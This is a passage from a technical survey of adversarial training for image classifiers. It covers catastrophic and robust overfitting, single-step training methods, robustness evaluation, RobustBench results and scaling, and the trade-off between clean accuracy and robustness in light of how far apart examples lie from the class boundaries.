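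The network has learned to resist perturbations of about the length used in training, and little else. Teymourian and colleagues attacked an FGSM-trained network with FGSM steps of several lengths. Its accuracy was 38.17% at 3/255, far lower than at 5/255 (91.33%, which is above the clean accuracy in the table) or at 9/255 (58.07%). Along the direction of the attack, the loss rises to a peak near the original image and then falls before the full step ends. FGSM steps past the peak to a point where the loss is low, while PGD finds the peak by taking smaller steps. Teymourian and colleagues call this "epsilon overfitting" and attribute it to training perturbations of large and nearly constant size.

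Once this happens, training tends to make it worse. Some of the supposed adversarial examples now have a lower loss than the images they came from, so training on them doesn't remove the peak. Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, links these "abnormal adversarial examples" to the onset of the collapse and reports that suppressing them can prevent it.

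The collapse can be detected slightly before it shows up in accuracy. Teymourian and colleagues track the angle between the input gradients before and after the step. The cosine of that angle is near 1 when the loss is close to linear and drops towards zero when the loss surface bends sharply. In one FGSM run, the cosine began to fall around batch 3,775, while accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly separated only around batch 3,825. Ordinary single-step training already computes both gradients, so the check adds almost no computation.

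Mehouachi and Jabari link the collapse of single-step training to the norm. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, training collapsed under l_∞ at 8/255 but stayed stable under l_2 at 32/255. They argue that collapse is a risk when the gradient is concentrated in a few coordinates, because the sign step still moves all the others by the full ε. They measure concentration with (‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂)², which is roughly the number of coordinates that contribute substantially to the gradient g. For the gradient (3, −4, 0.01), it is 1.97 out of 3. Their method uses an l_p norm with a lower p when the gradient is concentrated and a higher p when it is spread out.

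Large differences in perturbation size confound the comparison between the two norms. On a CIFAR-10 image, an l_2 perturbation of 32/255 has about a fourteenth of the l_2 length of a full l_∞ perturbation of 8/255, and smaller perturbations are less likely to cause a collapse under any norm. In Mehouachi and Jabari's results at a fixed ε, low values of p prevented the collapse but gave less robustness to l_∞ attacks, while values of 32 or more only delayed the collapse.

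### Single-step training at larger radii

Most remedies keep the single step but vary its starting point or size. Wong and colleagues proposed starting at a random point in the ball, which made FGSM training work in the table above. The same change failed on a larger network, WideResNet-28-10, which ended with 84.12% accuracy on clean data, 92.10% under FGSM and 0.06% under ten-step PGD.

Teymourian and colleagues compared four later methods at four radii on CIFAR-10:

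- ATAS gives each image its own step size, which is smaller when the image's gradient is large.
- MultiGrad computes gradients at three random starting points and moves only those coordinates on which all three agree about the direction.
- N-FGSM starts from random noise of up to 2ε per coordinate, takes a step of ε, and doesn't clip the result back to the ball.
- SORA, their own method, adjusts the step size to the curvature of the loss.

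SORA sets its maximum step size by comparing the slope of the loss in the step direction at the start and end of the step. If g is the gradient at the start and g′ is the gradient at the end, the ratio of the slopes is r = sign(g)·g′/‖g‖₁. This ratio is 1 if the loss is linear, 0 if the slope has vanished by the end of the step, and negative if the loss has begun to fall. The maximum step is 0.02/(1 − r), capped at 2ε, when r is below 1, and 2ε otherwise. At ε = 8/255, the cap is 16 grey levels and applies as long as at least 68% of the slope remains. The maximum falls to about 5 grey levels when r is 0 and to about 2.5 when r is −1. Each colour value then takes a random step between zero and the maximum. SORA uses a running average of r from earlier batches, so it needs no extra passes through the network.

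The table gives accuracy under ten-step PGD, with clean accuracy in brackets. Each column shows networks trained at that radius.

| Method | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAS | 61.5% (90.6%) | 41.9% (87.3%) | 12.1% (86.9%) | 8.9% (83.9%) |
| MultiGrad | 66.5% (87.6%) | 48.2% (80.6%) | 36.7% (73.5%) | 0.0% (74.9%) |
| N-FGSM | 66.4% (87.4%) | 48.7% (79.1%) | 37.5% (69.4%) | 29.2% (61.2%) |
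| SORA | 66.9% (87.9%) | 48.6% (79.9%) | 37.3% (72.2%) | 27.1% (67.7%) |

(For MultiGrad at 8/255 the figure comes from the paper's main CIFAR-10 results. The comparison across radii lists 43.33% there, which is identical to MultiGrad's AutoAttack accuracy and looks like a slip.)

At 4/255 all four methods work, and three of them perform almost equally well. MultiGrad still appears to work at 12/255 but has no robustness left at 16/255. ATAS fails earlier, and its results at 12/255 varied widely between runs. N-FGSM and SORA remain robust at every radius tested. At 16/255 N-FGSM is about two points more robust and SORA has about six points more clean accuracy, so neither is clearly better. Teymourian and colleagues generally used the settings recommended by each method's creators, without tuning them for each problem. Other settings might have prevented MultiGrad or ATAS from failing, although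 a method that needs several trial runs to find its settings loses much of its speed advantage.

The two surviving methods, N-FGSM and SORA, also train outside the ball. N-FGSM adds a step of ε to noise of up to 2ε, and SORA adds a step of up to 2ε to noise of up to ε. Both can therefore move a colour value by 3ε, which is 24 grey levels at a nominal radius of 8/255 and 48 at 16/255. The training images keep their original labels, so these methods need those labels to stay correct beyond ε, even though the test attack stays within ε.

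Single-step methods that work on CIFAR-10 can fail on other data. On PathMNIST, a set of small colour images of colorectal tissue in nine classes, N-FGSM had 1.90% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 35.54% for SORA and 50.70% for ten-step PGD training. Without its adaptive step, SORA's accuracy against a ten-step PGD attack fell from 45.56% to 17.23%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, however, SORA nearly always chose its maximum step, so most of its success there must come from the random variation. Single-step training has become much more dependable since 2020, but multi-step training is still the safer choice where computing time allows.

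TRADES can also fail in other ways. With a different network on PathMNIST, it scored exactly 18.64% on clean images and under every attack, which is the score of a network that predicts the most common class for every image.

### Robust overfitting

Even when each step searches thoroughly for a perturbation, training for too long can make a network less robust on new images. Rice, Wong and Kolter described this in 2020 for networks trained with PGD and called it robust overfitting. Robust accuracy kept rising on the training images, but on the test images it peaked, typically soon after the first cut in the learning rate, and then declined. This decline on new images is gradual, whereas catastrophic overfitting is a sudden loss of robustness to attacks other than the one used in training. In ordinary training, extra epochs usually do little harm to clean test accuracy.

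Their remedy, still a sensible precaution, was to measure robust accuracy on held-out images during training and keep the weights that scored best. Many recent recipes also keep a running average of the weights and use it as the final network. Bartoldson and colleagues move this average 0.5% of the way toward the current weights at each step.

More data helps most directly, because a network can't memorize images it sees only once. The original CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000 images, and a long run shows each of them hundreds of times. Bartoldson and colleagues trained on up to hundreds of millions of synthetic images from generative models, and in the runs for their scaling study the network saw nearly every image just once. Some overfitting remained, and it set in sooner when the synthetic images had worse FID, a measure of how much generated images differ statistically from real ones.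 Since these runs hardly repeated an image, the network was probably fitting peculiarities of the generated images that real test images don't share.

Lin proposes that overfitting in ordinary training, robust overfitting and catastrophic overfitting have a common cause, which is that the network "over-memorises" particular training patterns and generalizes worse as a result. If that is right, one remedy might work against all three, and Lin proposes a general framework intended to do this.

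### Why evaluation needs a stronger attack

The search in each training step returns a perturbation whose loss is at most the true maximum in the ball, so training reduces a lower bound on the worst-case loss. It can do this by making the network more robust, which also lowers the true maximum, or by changing the loss surface so that the search no longer finds the maximum. An evaluator who reuses the same search can't distinguish the two, because both make the search less successful.

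Three networks from Teymourian and colleagues' experiments at 8/255 have nearly the same accuracy under FGSM. One of them was trained with NuAT, a single-step method that penalizes differences between the network's outputs on clean and perturbed images.

| Training method | Dataset and network | Under FGSM | Under 10-step PGD | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-step PGD | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 57.04% | 51.89% | 47.17% |
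| NuAT | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 56.08% | 29.37% | 7.13% |
| N-FGSM | PathMNIST, PreActResNet-18 | 55.39% | 18.84% | 1.90% |

A developer who tested only with FGSM would consider all three networks about equally robust. Ten-step PGD reveals much of the difference, but the NuAT network still looks four times as robust under it as under AutoAttack. For the PGD-trained network, the results of the two attacks differ by less than five points.

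A test should search for perturbations more thoroughly than training did, and preferably in a different way. Bartoldson and colleagues train with ten steps on the TRADES loss. They test the many networks in their scaling study with 40 PGD steps on another loss, which compares the output for the correct class with the highest output for a wrong one. This test usually gives an accuracy about one point above AutoAttack's and takes much less computation. They reserve AutoAttack for the networks whose robustness they report as final results.

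Training with such attacks would remove much of the gap but require too much computation. By Bartoldson and colleagues' accounting, a TRADES step with a 40-step search would take 87 units of computation, or 29 times as much as an ordinary training step. Testing on CIFAR-10 requires attacking 10,000 images once, whereas 30 epochs of training on the original dataset require 1.5 million separate searches.

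## How much robustness this buys and how much accuracy it costs

Mądry and colleagues used PGD to train the 2018 network in the earlier examples, which has 44.04% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Much of the progress since then came from synthetic training images. Wang and colleagues reached 70.69% in 2023 with 50 million images from diffusion models, and a year later Bartoldson and colleagues used 300 million to reach 73.71%, the current record on the RobustBench leaderboard. The figures below come from an April 2026 copy of the leaderboard.

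| Network | Extra training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues (2018) | none | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| TRADES (2019) | none | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| Best result without extra images (2024) | none | 86.10% | 58.09% |
| Wang and colleagues (2023) | 50 million synthetic | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |

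Better methods and networks have raised robust accuracy by 14 points since 2018 using only CIFAR-10's own 50,000 training images. The other 16 points came from runs that also used extra images, usually with larger networks. Larger networks are more robust even when the data stay the same. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) trained three networks with 100 million synthetic images each, and their robust accuracy was 58.50%, 63.38% and 66.10%, from smallest to largest.

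Bunzel gives a higher record, 75.28%, for a network from *MeanSparse* (2024), by Amini and colleagues. MeanSparse inserts an operator before each activation function of an already trained network. The operator replaces a feature's value with that feature's average whenever the two are close, which removes small variations, including those that an attacker causes. But blocking small variations also blocks the gradients that an attack relies on. RobustBench therefore reran AutoAttack's two PGD-based attacks with a method that substitutes a usable gradient, and the score fell to 73.10%. That is 0.6 points below the score of the unmodified network, the record holder in the table. On another base network, the operator raised robust accuracy from 71.07% to 72.08% under AutoAttack but left only 68.94% under the adapted attack, so on this evidence it adds no robustness.

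The record of 73.71% has stood for two years. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed the network first in June 2026, and Bunzel notes that the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024.

### How far more data and larger networks could go

Bartoldson and colleagues got their record from a study of how robustness grows with scale. They trained eight networks, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million synthetic images. The images came from seven generators of different quality, with an FID between 35.54 (the worst) and 1.65 (the best). To the results they fitted a formula for the test loss, which mixes clean and adversarial performance:

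L = A/N^a + B(1 + FID)^s / D^b + E(1 + FID)^t.

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. The terms in N and D shrink as the network and dataset grow. The last term is a floor that better images can lower but a larger network or dataset cannot. If the synthetic images were statistically perfect (an FID of 0), the floor would be E.

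They fitted most of the constants to 40 training runs with the best generator, and fitted the two exponents for image quality to runs with three other generators. The formula accurately predicted the losses for two more generators. It fits poorly for the worst generator, so they also tried a version in which bad images limit how much extra data can help.

The formula also gives the best way to divide computation between network size and dataset size. With good images, ten times as much computation should go to a network about 3 times as large and a dataset about 3.3 times as large. With the worst images, a simpler fit gives a network 5.4 times as large and only 1.9 times as many images. By this standard, the record network of 2023 was too large for its dataset. A network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million, trained on more images with the same amount of computation, reached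 71.59%, almost a percentage point higher.

Further gains would take far more computation. The formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with perfect synthetic images. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would also score about 90% on the attacked images, because some of these no longer fit their labels. Reaching that level would take roughly 10^30 arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. That is nearly a billion times as many operations as the record network took, which was just over 10^21.

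The position of the ceiling depends partly on the formula chosen. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a plain power law, which has no floor, to the lowest loss at each level of computation. For images with an FID of 1.76, it predicts a loss of 0.50 at 10^25 operations. The main formula predicts 0.61 there and never goes below 0.56 for the same images. The largest runs are about ten thousand times too small to show which formula is right, so the case for a ceiling near 90% rests heavily on the human results. The estimate of the computation required is an extrapolation over nine orders of magnitude, and a more efficient training method would change it.

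### The cost in clean accuracy

On CIFAR-10, the clean accuracy of adversarially trained networks has risen along with their robust accuracy, but it is still below that of the best ordinary networks. Papers on adversarial training rarely report the size of this gap, so Bunzel built VanillaBench to measure it. For each of the 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench, VanillaBench subtracts an ordinary model's clean accuracy from the robust model's. One comparison uses the best ordinary model on the dataset. Another uses an ordinary model with the same architecture as the robust one, or a related architecture if no figure exists for the same one.

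| Dataset and ball | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Gap to best ordinary model | Gap to same or related architecture | Gap to same architecture only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l_∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | −12.01 | −7.59 | −7.92 |
| CIFAR-10, l_2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | −7.71 | −3.50 | −4.04 |
| CIFAR-100, l_∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | −29.47 | −17.47 | −13.96 |
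| ImageNet, l_∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | −17.88 | −8.52 | −8.52 |

(The gaps are mean differences in percentage points. The last column covers 41, 9, 10 and 30 models.)

The accuracy gap to the best ordinary model reflects differences in architecture and pre-training as well as adversarial training. Comparing models of the same architecture removes part of this problem, and the gap is still between 4 and 14 points. The last column is also the safer comparison for CIFAR-100. Bunzel puts the most robust CIFAR-100 model, at 75.13%, 20.21 points below a related ordinary network. That implies an ordinary accuracy of 95.34%, the figure he uses for the same network on CIFAR-10, so the 20.21-point gap probably overstates the loss of accuracy.

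The ordinary and robust networks in these comparisons come from different research groups, with different training methods and often different data, so none of the comparisons is a controlled experiment. The experiments by Teymourian and colleagues are better controlled. On CIFAR-10, their small network's clean accuracy was 13.6 points lower after ten-step PGD training than after ordinary training.

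How much accuracy the record network appears to lose also depends on which ordinary network it is compared with. Its clean accuracy of 93.68% is only 1.1 points below that of the ordinary network on RobustBench, but 5.8 points below that of the best ordinary CIFAR-10 model in VanillaBench, which reaches 99.50%. The record network misclassifies 632 of the 10,000 unaltered test images, compared with 50 for the best ordinary model.

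On the CIFAR-10 list, the gap in clean accuracy between robust models and the best ordinary model varies widely with the design. A five-layer network with provable robustness has the largest gap, 54.77 points. Its clean accuracy is 44.73%, and its robustness is proven for 32.24% of the test images. A system that mixes a robust classifier with an ordinary one has the smallest gap, 4.27 points, with 95.23% clean and 68.06% robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy is 1.6 points higher than the record network's, but its robust accuracy is 5.7 points lower.

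### Evidence that an attacker can reverse

High clean accuracy and high robust accuracy may require different classifiers. Tsipras and colleagues (2019) proved that, for a particular data distribution, any classifier with high clean accuracy has low robust accuracy.

Suppose each input has one strong value, +1 or −1, that matches the sign of the label 90% of the time, and 400 weak values. Each weak value averages 0.1 in the direction of the label but carries random noise with a standard deviation of 1, so it is a poor predictor on its own. The noise in the average of all 400 has a standard deviation of only 0.05, so the sign of that average is right about 98% of the time. An l_∞ attacker with ε = 0.2 can move every weak value against the label, which shifts their average from 0.1 to −0.1 and makes its sign right only about 2% of the time. The attacker cannot change the sign of the strong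 value. A classifier that uses only the strong value therefore has 90% accuracy with or without the attack, but any classifier with more than 90% clean accuracy has to use the weak values, whose average the attacker can reverse.

Whether 90% is the better result depends on how people would label the altered input. If they look only at the strong value, the label stays the same and the robust classifier is right to ignore the weak ones. But if the weak values are real evidence of the class, the original label is doubtful, because the altered input resembles the other class in 400 values and its original class in at most one. In the striped dataset from the TRADES paper, there is no doubt that the attack changes the true label.

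The conflict between robustness and accuracy also depends on the structure of the data. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Peng and Yang, 2026) cites a 2024 result by Javanmard and Mehrabi that the conflict can nearly vanish when the inputs depend on only a few underlying factors. Photographs may well have such structure, so a proof of the conflict for one artificial distribution does not establish that robustness must reduce accuracy on CIFAR-10.

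### Too few training examples

Schmidt and colleagues (2018) and Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) linked the difficulty of robust learning to a shortage of data. The leaderboard results support this link. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) trained the same type of network with and without extra data, and the extra data raised robust accuracy from 57.14% to 65.87% and clean accuracy from 85.29% to 91.10%. With 50 million synthetic images, Wang and colleagues raised both further on the same architecture, although they also changed the training method. Such large gains in both suggest that the loss of clean accuracy in adversarial training doesn't come only from a conflict between accuracy and robustness.

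When data are very scarce, adversarial training can even lower robust accuracy. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang prove this for a linear classifier in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (2022). One coordinate of each input is the signal, equal to r/2 for one class and −r/2 for the other, and the rest are noise. The attacker can change only the signal, by less than r/2, so its sign and the true label stay the same. A classifier that used only the signal would make no mistakes, even under attack.

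Suppose there are 50 training examples with 1,000 coordinates each, a signal of ±6, noise with a standard deviation of 1 and an attack of up to 4.5. Because there are far more noise coordinates than examples, chance patterns in the noise also separate the two classes in the training set, so the classifier with the widest margin relies on both the signal and the noise. The attack used in adversarial training shrinks the signal from 6 to 1.5, which cuts the classifier's weight on the signal, relative to the noise, to a quarter. The attack then moves the output less, but the noise in a new input is much more likely to overwhelm the signal. With a typical value for the random term in the paper's formula, the error rate under attack is about 2% after ordinary training and 31% after adversarial training.

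The same result holds for small l_1 balls, because the attacker there also concentrates the budget on the signal. Clarysse and colleagues also found the effect on CIFAR-10, with an attacker who blacks out a 2 × 2 patch of the image. Adversarial training gave a higher error under attack than ordinary training on small subsets of the data, but a lower error with enough training images.

These attacks directly remove information about the class, whereas an l_∞ attack spreads over all 3,072 colour values, many of which carry little of that information. At 8/255, adversarial training on the full CIFAR-10 training set clearly raises robust accuracy. The linear example is still important because the label assumption holds in it, yet a fixed ball can do harm without crossing the true boundary if there are too few examples to learn what distinguishes the classes.

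### The shape of the boundary

More data would remove the cost entirely only if some classifier were both as accurate and as robust as possible. Zhang, Peng and Yang show that this can fail even when the data distribution is fully known. Their analysis covers two classes and l_2 balls of radius ε, and takes the best possible clean error as its baseline. They prove that a classifier's extra error under attack lies between half of the following sum and the whole of it:

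(extra clean error) + (share of inputs with the model boundary within ε).

This share includes misclassified inputs, unlike the boundary error in TRADES, so it depends only on where the inputs and the model's decision boundary lie.

Suppose a region of cats contains a strip of width h where dogs are slightly more likely. If the classifier ignores the strip and labels everything there a cat, it loses little clean accuracy when the strip is narrow, because few inputs lie in it and their class is nearly a coin toss. If it draws a boundary around the strip, every input within ε of that boundary is open to attack. Up to constant factors, ignoring the strip adds h^(β+1) to the error under attack and drawing the boundary adds ε, where β describes how smoothly the probability of each class changes. If β is 1 and ε is 0.01, the two increases are equal at a width of about 0.1, so the most robust classifier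 ignores details up to about ten times as wide as the attack radius.

A distribution can contain many such strips, and the total cost depends on how many inputs have a nearly even chance of either class. Zhang, Peng and Yang work out how much robustness a classifier must give up to stay within a given allowance of extra clean error. In one case (β = 1, ε = 0.01, a moderate share of ambiguous inputs, unlimited data and all constants set to 1), their formula gives:

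| Allowed extra clean error | Extra error under attack |
|---|---|
| 0.1 points or less | 10 points |
| 0.8 points | 5 points |
| 3.2 points or more | 3.2 points |

These are orders of magnitude for the worst distribution of this kind, and they do not predict the results of any real network. In a simulation with 3,000 examples, Zhang, Peng and Yang found the same pattern, in which the error under attack hardly changed for small allowances, then fell, then levelled off. The roughest direction of the data determines the loss of accuracy, so greater smoothness in the other directions does not reduce its order of magnitude.

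This loss of accuracy is unavoidable partly because the analysis, like adversarial training, keeps the label fixed throughout the ball, so a classifier that correctly changes its answer within the ball is counted as wrong. If an empty gap wider than 2ε separated the classes, a classifier could place its boundary in the middle and lose no accuracy. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that inputs occur everywhere in the space, including right next to the boundary. Whether it applies to photographs therefore depends on how close they lie to the true boundary, relative to the training radius.

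## How the distance to the class boundary varies between examples

Training at radius ε treats every point within ε of an example as having the same true label, and it doesn't protect any example against perturbations larger than ε. If the distance from an example x to the true class boundary, ε*(x), differs widely between examples, the same radius can be too large for some of them and too small for others.

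### One radius for three examples

Suppose each input is a single number and the true class boundary is at 0, with the positive class above it and the negative class below. One negative training example lies at −0.05, and two positive ones lie at 0.05 and 0.5.

With ε = 0.1, the ball around −0.05 runs from −0.15 to 0.05, and the ball around 0.05 runs from −0.05 to 0.15. Both contain every number from −0.05 to 0.05. No threshold or more complicated rule can classify both balls correctly, because it would have to call those shared numbers both positive and negative. The ball around 0.5, in contrast, is too small. Any change smaller than 0.5 would leave that example's label the same, but its ball covers only the numbers from 0.4 to 0.6, so training covers only a fifth of the distance to the boundary.

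Lowering ε to 0.04 solves the first problem. The two balls near the boundary now end at −0.01 and 0.01, and any threshold between those values classifies both correctly. But the ball around the example at 0.5 now covers only 8% of the distance to the boundary. The radius must stay below 0.05 to keep the near examples' balls from reaching the true boundary, so it will always cover less than a tenth of the far example's distance.

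A classifier with a single threshold doesn't reveal the drawback of the small radius, because a threshold near 0 is also far from 0.5. A more flexible classifier could label everything between 0.1 and 0.45 negative and still make no mistake inside any of the three balls. Deep networks are at least this flexible, and the training objective doesn't penalize this error.

### Overly conservative training

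Researchers in robust optimization call a solution overly conservative if its uncertainty set includes cases that should not be there, so that the planner gives up ordinary performance for protection nobody needs. Too large a radius does the same damage. For example, if a delivery firm chose routes that would still work with every bridge in town closed on the same day, its vans would take longer every day to guard against something that never happens.

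For a classifier, the inputs that don't belong in the ball are those whose true label differs from that of the example at its centre. Suppose a dataset has 100 examples, with 5 at −0.05, 5 at 0.05, 45 at −0.5 and 45 at 0.5. The table compares two thresholds under an attack of radius 0.1.

| Threshold | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack, original labels | Accuracy under attack, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
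| 0 (the true boundary) | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| −0.06 | 95% | 95% | 90% |

The threshold at 0 classifies every input correctly, but the usual measure of robust accuracy counts all ten near examples as failures because the attacker can push each of them across the boundary, where the classifier correctly changes its answer. The threshold at −0.06 misclassifies the five examples at −0.05 but keeps its answer under attack for the five at 0.05. It therefore has higher robust accuracy, although it is less accurate on clean inputs and also less accurate under attack when the attacked inputs are scored by their true labels.

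Training minimizes a loss rather than the number of errors, which can lead to a different bad solution. For the two near examples alone, the worst-case logistic loss of a linear model is lowest when the weight is zero. The model then gives each class a probability of one half regardless of the input.

### The Narrow Corridor experiment

Pagliardini and colleagues built a two-dimensional dataset, Narrow Corridor, to show both failures at once. Its two classes lie on either side of a gap that is narrow at the bottom left and widens towards the top right. They trained neural networks on it with ordinary training, PGD adversarial training, TRADES, and their own method, which moves each example towards inputs where the model is least certain. They repeated the comparison at five radii from 0.05 to 0.45, each time using ten steps of 0.05, enough to reach the edge of the largest ball.

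Ordinary training separated the classes, but its boundary ran very close to some of the examples. With a radius small enough for the end where the classes are close together, PGD and TRADES placed the boundary badly at the wide end, where it could have been much further from both classes. With a larger radius, both methods misclassified training examples at the narrow end. Pagliardini and colleagues' method came close to the boundary with the widest margin even at twice the radius.

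The evidence comes from plots of the boundaries learned on a dataset designed to produce this problem. The experiment shows how the failure works, but how often it happens with photographs depends on how distances to the class boundary vary in real data.

### Why the boundary oscillates

A radius that is too large can also prevent training from converging. At ε = 0.1, the worst perturbations move the positive example at 0.05 to −0.05 and the negative example at −0.05 to 0.05. The examples keep their original labels, so the training data contains the same two numbers with their labels swapped, and a model that fits them perfectly misclassifies both original examples. Pagliardini and colleagues describe the same problem for two clusters on a line. Once ε exceeds half the distance between the cluster means, training on the highest-loss perturbations fails to converge to the best boundary, and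 the resulting classifier can have zero accuracy.

Training updates the weights on small batches, which seldom contain equal numbers of examples from each side. A batch with more positive examples near the boundary lowers the threshold, and one with more negative examples raises it. These shifts shrink as the model fits both sides if the balls are separate, but they cannot both shrink if two balls with different labels overlap. At any shared point, the model gives at least one of the two labels a probability of one half or less. At least one of the two examples therefore has a worst-case loss of ln 2 or more, whatever the weights are, and training on that example keeps moving the boundary towards the other.

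Pagliardini and colleagues measured the boundary's movement on a second two-dimensional dataset, with one region where the classes are close and another where they are far apart. They trained with a radius that suited only the second region and counted how often the model's answer changed at each point of the plane during training. The boundary swung widely with PGD, but with their own method it moved less and stayed mostly near the true boundary. They note that practitioners would not deliberately choose a radius that violates the label assumption, but avoiding one requires knowing where the violation begins.

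### How far apart real images lie

Nobody can compute ε*(x) for a photograph, so researchers have used the distance to the nearest image of another class instead. Pagliardini and colleagues plotted this l_2 distance for the CIFAR-10 training images and found that it varies widely. A radius chosen for the closest pairs therefore seems much smaller than necessary for most images.

*How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) reports the smallest and largest distances from an image to the nearest image of another class for several datasets. On CIFAR-10, these are 3.61 and 18.57 in the l_2 norm, compared with a usual budget of 0.5. The table lists the l_∞ distances, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column gives half the smallest distance, the radius at which balls begin to overlap.

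| Dataset | Smallest distance | Largest distance | Half the smallest, in grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.88 | 1.00 | 112 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.36 | 1.00 | 46 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.27 | 0.70 | 34 |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | 0.27 | 0.71 | 34 |
| German traffic signs | 0.07 | 0.62 | 9 |

MNIST distances are nearly uniform because almost every pixel is close to black or white, and turning one digit into another means flipping at least one pixel almost completely. Distances between traffic signs vary by a factor of nine. A radius of 0.3, which is common on MNIST, is too large for traffic signs, and even 8/255 barely fits between the closest pair.

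Accuracy and robustness must conflict on CIFAR-10 once the balls around two images from different classes overlap, which starts at half the distance between the images, a radius of about 0.135. Risse and colleagues conclude that the conflict starts at about 0.25, where an attacker could turn one image completely into the other. Both values are far above 8/255, or 0.031.

The same paper has some evidence that networks could keep the model boundary farther from the examples than they do. Risse and colleagues took published networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST that had been trained to resist perturbations of up to 0.1, and plotted the share of test images that an attack could make them misclassify at each radius. Both curves changed slope at about 0.1. Risse and colleagues suggest this may be a sign of overfitting to the chosen radius, in which training moves the model boundary only just past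 the required distance. On MNIST, the distances between images would allow a radius more than four times as large.

Training at one radius doesn't give every image the same margin, either. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, searched for the nearest point of the model boundary around 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, that their networks classified correctly. For a network trained at an l_2 radius of 0.5, their accuracy figures imply the following distribution:

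| l_2 distance to the nearest model boundary found | Images |
|---|---|
| up to 0.1 | 5 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 23 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 32 |
| 1 to 2 | 37 |
| more than 2 | 3 |

The training target was a distance of at least 0.5 for every image, and 28 of the 100 images fell short. These distances depend on the network, since training moves the model's boundary. A small distance may therefore mean that an image is ambiguous or just that the network has learned it badly.

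### Whether balls overlap in real data

In *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, which proposed a separate radius for each image, Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019) argue that the usual radius on CIFAR-10 is already too large. They write that for commonly used values of ε, the balls around images of different classes overlap, so a network cannot keep its answer constant in every ball. They illustrate this with a training image of a bird whose ball at 8/255 contains images of deer. A network that learns to answer "bird" throughout the ball would misclassify such deer at test time. Other images, they say, could tolerate a much larger radius. They don't report measured distances between the classes to support the claim of overlap.

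Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, did measure them. For every training image in four datasets, they found the exact nearest training image with a different label in l_∞, and they did the same for every test image. The smallest distances were:

| Dataset | Twice the attack radius | Between training images | From test to training images |
|---|---|---|---|
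| MNIST | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Even the closest pair of CIFAR-10 images is more than three times as far apart as the distance at which their balls would start to overlap. The margin is smaller on SVHN, but the balls still don't overlap.

The separation has a few exceptions. SVHN contains a duplicate image with conflicting labels and one very noisy image, so the figure of 0.094 excludes three of the 73,257 training images. Restricted ImageNet has three duplicate pairs and two noisy images. No radius satisfies the label assumption for two identical images with different labels, but these are mistakes in the datasets, and removing them is better than shrinking every ball.

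*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (2019) reaches a similar result with a different method. It matches an example of one class with an example of another when an attacker could move both to the same point. Any classifier must make at least one error on each matched pair, so the number of pairs gives a minimum error rate under attack. For l_∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, that minimum stays at zero up to a radius of about 0.2. This radius is larger than half of Yang and colleagues' smallest distance, probably because the calculation compares only two classes and so includes fewer close pairs.

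### A classifier for separated data

Yang and colleagues prove that if every two examples of different classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is correct throughout every ball of radius r around an example. This classifier predicts the class that has the member closest to the input.

In the proof, an example has a score of 0 for its own class and at least 2 for every other class. Moving it by at most r changes each score by at most 1, because the distance to any set of points cannot change by more than the distance moved. Its own class then scores at most 1 and the others at least 1, so the original label still has the lowest score, except for a possible tie at the edge of the ball. On CIFAR-10, a training image moved by an attacker with a radius of 0.031 stays within 0.031 of its own class and at least 0.181 from every other class.

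*Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) shows that a two-layer network built from l_∞ distances, with as many hidden units as there are training examples, can provably classify every ball correctly. The network stores the whole dataset and looks up the nearest example. A new image may well be closer to a training image of the wrong class than to any of its own, in which case the lookup fails even without an attack.

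Yang and colleagues recognize that their theorem needs the distance to every possible member of a class, while they measured only the images in the datasets. They argue that close pairs must at least be rare, since the test sets contain none, and conclude that the trade-off between robustness and accuracy is "not intrinsic". They also point out that the distribution Tsipras and colleagues used to prove such a trade-off isn't separated, because its random noise can put inputs of the two classes arbitrarily close together. The proof also requires a radius of at least twice the average size of the weak values.

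### Two explanations for the lost accuracy

If separate balls make full robustness possible, something else must explain the low accuracy of trained networks, and Yang and colleagues look to generalization. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 99.84% of the training images correctly, and about 93% under a ten-step PGD attack. On test images the figures were 83.51% and 43.51%. As far as the PGD attack could detect, the network had learned to give the original label throughout nearly all the training balls, which would be impossible if many of them overlapped balls from other classes.

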